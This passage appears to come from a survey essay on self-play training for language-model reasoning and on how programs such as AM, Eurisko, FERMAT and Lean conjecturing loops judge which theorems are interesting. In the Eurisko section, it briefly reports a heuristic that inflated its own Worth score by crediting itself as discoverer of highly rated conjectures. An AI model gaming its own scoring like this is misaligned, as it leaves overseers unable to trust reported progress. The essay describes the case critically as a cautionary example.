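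Training can also make some problems solvable while it puts others out of reach. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others became unsolvable. Some of the new successes may be luck, because a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. But when the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's, and luck is a less likely explanation for that. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing.

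Pass@$k$ helps to distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of old ones, but it doesn't show whether the practice problems were good, because sensible problems could produce either. Practice that raises a success rate from 1% to 90% is very useful, even though the original model would probably have succeeded at least once in 256 attempts.

### Absolute Zero under the same tests

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi applied these tests to Absolute Zero, using Qwen Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better than the starting models when given few attempts and worse when given many, though the deficit wasn't statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that self-play preserves more of a model's range than training on human problems does, perhaps because the proposed tasks vary. Yang's results weaken this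 contrast, since most of the reversals reported for human problems weren't significant either.

Self-play left about 46% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model exactly unchanged, compared with a larger share after reinforcement learning on human problems and a smaller share after training on worked solutions. Chae and colleagues think this intermediate figure reflects the model's two roles, creating new data and learning from it. But the publicly released models they compared could differ in much besides the source of their problems, and the number of changed parameters doesn't show whether the changes were useful.

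Entropy fell during self-play, as it usually does in training on human problems, but it stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role. The proposed questions became harder during training, as measured by how often the models solved questions from different stages. When Chae and colleagues changed the proposer's reward to peak at a pass rate of one half, as R-Zero's does, validation accuracy ended 2% lower, so that reward probably isn't what makes R-Zero work.

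They also offer a proof that Absolute Zero can't go beyond its starting model. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already produces, so an answer with probability zero keeps probability zero. This holds for the idealised update in the proof, but the limit is weaker in practice because language models normally give every fragment of text some probability, however small. If training doubled the probability of a one-in-a-billion solution 30 times, the model would produce it almost every time. The proof also treats each problem separately, but in a real model, practice on one problem changes the answers to others, as it did with Prakash and Buvanesh's star-shaped graphs.

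### Controls

The most common control is to leave the proposer untrained. Absolute Zero kept about four fifths of its gain without proposer training. Zhang and colleagues tested six models and found that a frozen proposer produced between half and nine tenths of the gain, measured from the score after preliminary training. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write Lua programs and predict their outputs, then trained it on the correct outputs of the programs it got wrong. After three rounds, each using programs from the latest version of the model, accuracy on a new exam had risen from 8.3% to 16.7%. Training on the same number of programs from the original model gave 14.6%, and the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

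These results suggest that training the proposer often improves results only modestly, at least in short runs. The content of the problems may still matter, because even an untrained proposer has learned from human writing what a sensible problem looks like. A model can also leave a lot of its ability unused. On Schröder's exam, the original model got at least 47.3% right when it could reason before answering, far more than self-play achieved without reasoning.

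A model trained from scratch has no pretrained ability to draw out. Minimo, the clearest example, improved on textbook theorems, though only elementary ones. The small artificial language that Pu and colleagues used is a partial control, because their model was pretrained but had never seen the language. With the filter on, accuracy rose much less in that language than in Python. This would be expected if much of the Python gain came from pretraining, but the tasks also differed in difficulty and room for improvement.

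Another control uses a fixed set of problems that no baseline can solve. However, selecting problems because a model failed them makes any change in its answers look like progress. Schröder's original exam consisted of 889 programs that the model had failed to predict, and after one round of training the number of correct answers rose from 12 to between 92 and 131. On the new exam, which wasn't selected this way, the same round added only 0.4 percentage points. The model had gained some correct answers and lost others, but the original exam could show almost none of the losses because the model started with only 12 correct answers.

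A comparison with a baseline trained on the same hard problems, but without the proposed ones, is much better evidence for the proposed problems than a comparison with an untrained model. SOAR included this comparison, and the student trained with the teacher's questions solved about twice as many of the hard test problems as the student trained without them. Both students trained on the hard problems, so any ability that this training alone could draw out should have helped both.

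The most direct test of whether the proposer's choice of content matters would use random valid tasks. A program could assemble Python functions at random, keep a set whose pass rates have the same distribution as those of the proposer's tasks, and train an identical solver on the same number of them. If this solver did as well on human tests, the proposer's choice of content would have added nothing measurable beyond difficulty. The version of SGS without targets, which did no better than having no proposer, comes fairly close to this test. But a trained model wrote those problems, so they weren't random, and Bailey and colleagues didn't match their difficulty to that of the problems written for particular targets.

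## What makes a problem interesting

A solver's test scores don't show whether the problems it practised on were worth solving for their own sake. Since the 1970s, programs that explore mathematics have needed a way to judge which statements are interesting, because they can produce far more true ones than anyone would want to read. Many of them score each concept or statement on how interesting it is and develop the highest-scoring ones first.

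### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and 242 hand-written heuristics. According to a survey from 2000, *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, AM kept a list of up to 4,000 tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or looking for conjectures about it. The heuristics generated these tasks and attached numbers to the reasons for doing them. AM combined the numbers into one score per task and carried out the highest-scoring task next. Its heuristics rated a concept as more interesting if AM had reached it in more than one way, and as dull if several attempts to find examples had turned up few.

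In this way AM reinvented prime numbers. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture and at the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which says that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. (AM could test such statements on examples but not prove them.)

The scores depended heavily on the user. Lenat wrote that users could "kick AM in one direction or another". A user could interrupt AM to name a concept, which marked it as interesting. Of the 43 heuristics that scored concepts, 33 passed on interest from elsewhere, for example from one concept to closely related ones. If Lenat named division, AM became much more likely to find the number of divisors, and then the primes, which have exactly two. AM could invent only about 170 concepts in a session, so a few hints had a large effect.

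AM eventually stopped finding much. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* attributes this to AM's fixed heuristics. AM had moved into new fields but couldn't discover heuristics suited to them, much as Minimo later couldn't add to its library of facts.

Lenat also came to think that AM's early success owed a lot to the programming language Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and created new ones by slightly changing the code. For example, making both inputs of multiplication equal gives squaring. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, such changes often produced meaningful concepts. When Lenat applied the same kinds of change to heuristics, the results were almost always useless. AM had therefore been using its scores to choose from an unusually good set of candidates.

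According to Colton and colleagues, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised both AM's methods and the accuracy of Lenat's account of them. Lenat responded the same year in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, written with John Seely Brown, in which they also blamed AM's limits on its inability to find new heuristics. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared. Tom Dietterich considered AM's behaviour a success but its methodology a failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. This seems right, since the hints, the heuristics and Lisp could each explain a large part of what AM found.

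Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could change its own heuristics. Every concept and heuristic had a number called its Worth, with a maximum of about 1,000. According to the journalist George Johnson, when Eurisko designed fleets for a space battle game, energy guns started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after simulated battles showed how easily armour stopped them. Here the scores depended on battle results, which came from outside the program.

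Eurisko had no such test for the Worth of a heuristic. One of the first heuristics it wrote quickly reached a Worth of 999. Eurisko's developers were excited until they found that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. A degenerate self-posed problem has the same fault.

### Six kinds of measure

Colton and colleagues compared AM with four later programs and found six main ways of judging a concept or conjecture:

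| Measure | What usually scores well |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | a conjecture that fits all the examples the program has |
| Novelty | something the program hasn't already found in another form |
| Surprise | a conjecture that links very different concepts |
| Applicability | something that applies to many of the program's examples |
| Comprehensibility | a concept with a short definition |
| Utility | something that serves a task set by the user |

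A good theorem can score well on some of these measures and badly on others. Colton and colleagues' program HR led to the theorem that if a number's divisors add up to a prime, then it has a prime number of divisors. For example, 16 has five divisors (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), which add up to 31, and both 5 and 31 are prime. The theorem is short, and it is surprising because there is no obvious reason for the sum to affect the count. But it scores badly on applicability, because it applies to only six numbers up to 100 (2, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 64).

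Programs can also interpret the same measurement in opposite ways. One might rate "even prime number" as dull because 2 is the only example, while another might rate it as interesting for the same reason. A program therefore has to weigh the measures against each other, and in these early systems a person usually chose the weights.

Graffiti, the only one of the five programs that mathematicians developed and used, has a useful test of novelty. It conjectures inequalities about graphs (networks of points and lines) and keeps a new one only if it is sharper than all the earlier ones for at least one graph. A test like this could remove many of the loose inequalities that STP's proposer generated, if the system already had a sharper one to compare them with.

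### Compression as value

Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, propose a single measure in place of these six. They treat a library of theorems as a compressed version of everything one can prove. A good library takes few bits to write down, yet many provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. A theorem is valuable if adding it improves the library.

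This rules out some easy ways to cheat. Joining a hundred theorems into one with "and" saves almost no length, because the combined statement is about as long as the list. An ugly variant of a known theorem is no use either, unless it is shorter or helps prove something the original doesn't.

An older and simpler measure is the length of a proof divided by the length of its statement, which is also what STP's elegancy filter uses. The two measures give opposite verdicts on the following theorems:

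- There are infinitely many primes.
- 1,000,003 is prime.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes about four steps: multiply any finite list of primes together, add 1, take a prime factor of the result, and observe that it can't be on the list. The obvious proof that 1,000,003 is prime takes 168 trial divisions, one for each prime below 1,000. Both statements are short, so the ratio of proof length to statement length is far higher for the second theorem, whose proof is a routine calculation.

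Euclid's theorem scores higher on compression because it shows in one step that there is a prime above any given number. The other theorem shows this only for numbers below 1,000,003, and it isn't needed even for those once Euclid's theorem is in the library. The value of a theorem therefore depends on what the library already contains.

The ratio can be far more misleading than this. *Compression is all you need* gives the example of theorems stating that a formal system has no proof of $0=1$ with fewer than $k$ symbols. One can name an enormous $k$ in very few symbols, but in a sufficiently rich system, any proof of the theorem has length at least proportional to $\sqrt{k}$, so the ratio can be arbitrarily large. Yet each of these theorems is just one of an endless family, and few people would care about any particular one.

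To correct for this, *Compression is all you need* suggests borrowing PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A walker moves at random through a library, mostly from a theorem to something its proof cites. The chance of moving from $u$ to $v$ is

$$P(v,u)=\alpha\,\frac{w(u,v)}{W(u)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{J(v)}{Z}.$$

Here $w(u,v)/W(u)$ is the share of $u$'s citations that go to $v$, and $J(v)/Z$ is $v$'s share of the library's total compression score. A theorem ranks highly if the walker visits it often, which rewards results that support other good results. But the walker also jumps to theorems with high compression scores, which depend partly on the proof-to-statement ratio. If one pointless theorem held half of the total score and $\alpha$ were 0.85, it would get at least 7.5% of all visits even if no proof cited it, so one would have to cap the scores first.

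*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) treats a simply stated theorem as important if citing it spares people a complicated proof. It measures a proof's complexity by the total length of all the statements in it.

Nobody can compute Bengio and Whitammer's measure exactly, because it refers to all provable statements. They suggest approximating it by how often later proofs use a theorem, but a proposer has to choose its problems before any later proofs have used them.

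### Learning a score from a textbook

Researchers can compare such scores in FERMAT, an environment from Tsoukalas and colleagues that builds new concepts from old ones by fixed rules. The team listed 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory book, and 67 for a finite field with 27 elements. An exploration earns one point for each listed item it reaches.

EvoAbstract searches for a good score by evolving short Python programs. In each of 64 rounds, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini receives some of the best-scoring programs so far and writes new ones. Each new program guides several explorations and is kept or discarded based on the average number of points they earn. Every eight rounds, the model also extracts useful pieces of code from the best programs for later programs to reuse. FunSearch, an earlier method, works in much the same way but doesn't save pieces of code.

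These are the average numbers of items reached from three starting points:

| What guides the exploration | Zero and "plus one" | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility alone | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best program from FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Best program from EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolving a program helped most when the system started with some arithmetic. EvoAbstract also saves pieces of code, which did not clearly help. It was ahead from only one starting point, by 1.6 items, and the standard deviation across its four runs there was 10.5.

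Comprehensibility was the best of the hand-written measures, and novelty did about as well as random choice. This is weak evidence against novelty because the formula, as printed, gives a concept a higher score if more of the other concepts have the same examples, which is the opposite of novelty.

Programs earned credit here only for rediscovering what a textbook already contained. The obvious fact that every number divides itself counted as much as Goldbach's conjecture, and an important new concept would have counted for nothing. The best programs rediscovered only about 13% of the number theory list. They also scored the concept of equality too highly, which led to many redundant or vacuous statements. The experiment shows that a program can learn to imitate human choices in a small area, but it can't show whether the same score would be high for something worthwhile that people haven't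 thought of.

### Finding a theorem without a score

In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025) tried to rediscover a research theorem without scoring how interesting conjectures are. Their Conjecturing-Proving Loop uses OpenAI's o3 model, without training it, as both proposer and solver. The proposer takes a library of definitions and theorems as input and writes new conjectures. Lean rejects any that follow directly from a theorem already in the library or in Mathlib. The solver has up to 16 attempts to prove each remaining conjecture, with Lean's error messages as feedback, and every proved conjecture joins the library.

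The starting library defined three little-known properties of sets in topology, the study of shapes and spaces in terms of "open" sets. Kasaura and colleagues named the properties P1, P2 and P3 so that the model wouldn't recognise them. They wanted to see whether the loop would find that the overlap of two sets with property P2 also has that property. This is the hardest part of showing that the P2 sets obey the rules for open sets, and so form a topology of their own. The theorem is valuable partly because everything mathematicians know about topologies in general then applies to these sets.

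The loop found the theorem in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler loop, in which the model wrote each statement together with its proof, never found it in 20 runs of the same total length, although it produced more theorems (an average of 328 per run, compared with 106).

Kasaura and colleagues explain the difference with a small model. If the proposer writes a statement with probability $s$ and each attempt to prove it succeeds with probability $r$, the simple loop yields the theorem in proportion to $s\,r$. With $N$ attempts per statement, this becomes

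$$s\,\bigl(1-(1-r)^N\bigr).$$

Suppose one statement has $r=0.5$, another has $r=0.01$, and the proposer writes them equally often. The simple loop produces the easy theorem 50 times as often as the hard one. With 16 attempts per statement, the ratio falls to about 7. Separating the roles therefore makes hard theorems more common relative to easy ones, whether or not they are interesting.

The growing library also helped the solver, which could re-prove 99% of the loop's theorems with the earlier theorems in its prompt, compared with 91% with only the definitions.

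But people had chosen the three properties because mathematicians already considered them important, and they knew which theorem to look for among the hundred or so in each library. Nothing in the loop singled out that theorem, so the experiment tested whether the system could find a good theorem but not whether it could recognise one.

### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which theorems mathematicians had already singled out. In Mathlib, contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, curators put some on lists of important theorems, and some have a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. For each group, Gangloff fitted a formula that predicts the choice from about 15 measurable features, such as proof length and how many layers of earlier results the theorem rests on.

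When a theorem marked as a main result was paired with an unmarked one from the same subfield, the formula ranked the marked theorem higher in 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The ratio of proof length to statement length reached only 69% by itself. A language model that judged the statement alone reached 76%, and the formula and the model together reached 81%. Adding how often later proofs used each theorem made no difference, which is encouraging for a proposer that has to judge problems before later proofs can use them.

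The three groups largely agreed, and a single set of weights retained 91% to 99% of the predictive power of the separate formulas. It favoured new results whose proofs are long for their statements and draw on a deep chain of earlier results from several subfields. The less predictable a theorem's statement was to a language model, the less likely people were to single it out. This goes against Bengio and Whitammer's suggestion that useful theorems tend to be surprising, though they meant surprise about whether a statement is true rather than about its wording.

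Mathematicians in different subfields didn't seem to differ in what they valued in a theorem, but individual authors had small, stable preferences. The weights partly transferred to the libraries of two other proof assistants, Metamath and HOL Light.

The formula was much worse at telling a theorem from its dull variants, the choice that matters most for a system like STP, whose conjectures are variants of known theorems. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, for example by weakening them or restricting them to a special case. The formula seemed to pick out the originals well at first, mostly because its input included the surrounding text, which somebody had written to lead up to the original. Without that text, it ranked the original first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. This small advantage didn't carry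 over to kinds of variant that weren't used to fit the formula.

These are records of what people chose to highlight, not ratings of machine-posed problems. A contributor may mark a theorem as a main result because it is useful for teaching or because convention treats it as one. Apart from the dull variants, all of the candidates were also theorems that someone had thought worth writing down.

### Structure or purpose

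One view is that interest follows from structure. *Compression is all you need* takes this view of human mathematics, and Bengio and Whitammer want an objective that doesn't require people to rate theorems. If interest does follow from structure, a machine could measure it directly from how much a theorem shortens other proofs and which fields it connects. Gangloff's results give this view some support, since structural features predict a good deal of what mathematicians choose, even across libraries.

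The opposing position is that a problem's interest depends on what people are trying to do and understand. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) argues that interest depends on history, including what mathematicians have already explored. People often invent a concept to solve a specific problem, and it becomes central because others find uses for it. Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, made a related point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding and that solved problems are only a proxy for it.

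Gangloff's findings on definitions fit this second position better. The features that predicted people's choice of theorems were much less accurate for definitions (61%, against 50% for guessing), while later use was a better predictor (68%). So the form of a new concept is a weak guide to its value, which is a problem for any system that invents its own theories.

### A theorem about a made-up game

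The two positions differ on the following hypothetical example. A machine invents a game in which a player starts with the number 1 and on each move either doubles the number or subtracts 3. The machine then proves that the player can never reach a multiple of 3. The short proof is that neither move can turn a number that isn't a multiple of 3 into one that is.

Nobody plays this game or has any reason to study it, but the theorem is structurally good. It is short, and it settles infinitely many questions at once, such as whether the player can reach 6, 9 or 12, which would otherwise each need their own copy of the argument. Proofs of other theorems about the game would probably use it often. A proposer rewarded for learning progress might pose problems like these, since a solver could get better at them.

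A defender of the structural position could say that the library should contain a more general theorem instead. The same argument works for any prime $p$ if the starting number isn't a multiple of $p$ and each move either multiplies by a non-multiple of $p$ or adds or subtracts a multiple of $p$. This theorem covers infinitely many similar games, so a compact library would keep it and drop the special case. This reply shows that compression can find the useful idea in a pointless example, but it works here because the game is essentially ordinary arithmetic. A more elaborate game could have theorems that don't generalise but still shorten many proofs about the game.

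Whether that counts as useful depends on which proofs the measure includes. Bengio and Whitammer's set of all provable statements includes every statement about every invented game. Measuring compression only on Mathlib would exclude the games, but people chose what went into Mathlib. Requiring a theorem to help outside its own theory would also reject the early theorems of a subject whose applications come later. Bengio and Whitammer point out that many theorems people discovered for their beauty later turned out to be useful.

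Appealing to human purposes gives the simpler answer that the theorem has little value because nobody wants to know about the game. But it doesn't help much with choosing between theorems within the game. Anyone who did care about the game would, for structural reasons, rather know that all multiples of 3 are out of reach than that 6 is.

Structure therefore seems a reasonable guide to which theorems matter within a subject, but a poor guide to which subjects matter. Gangloff's comparisons are consistent with this, because they were between theorems in the same subfield of a human-built library. A subject's value can also change while its theorems stay the same. If a teacher used the game to introduce the idea of a property that no move can change, the game's main theorem would become worth knowing.
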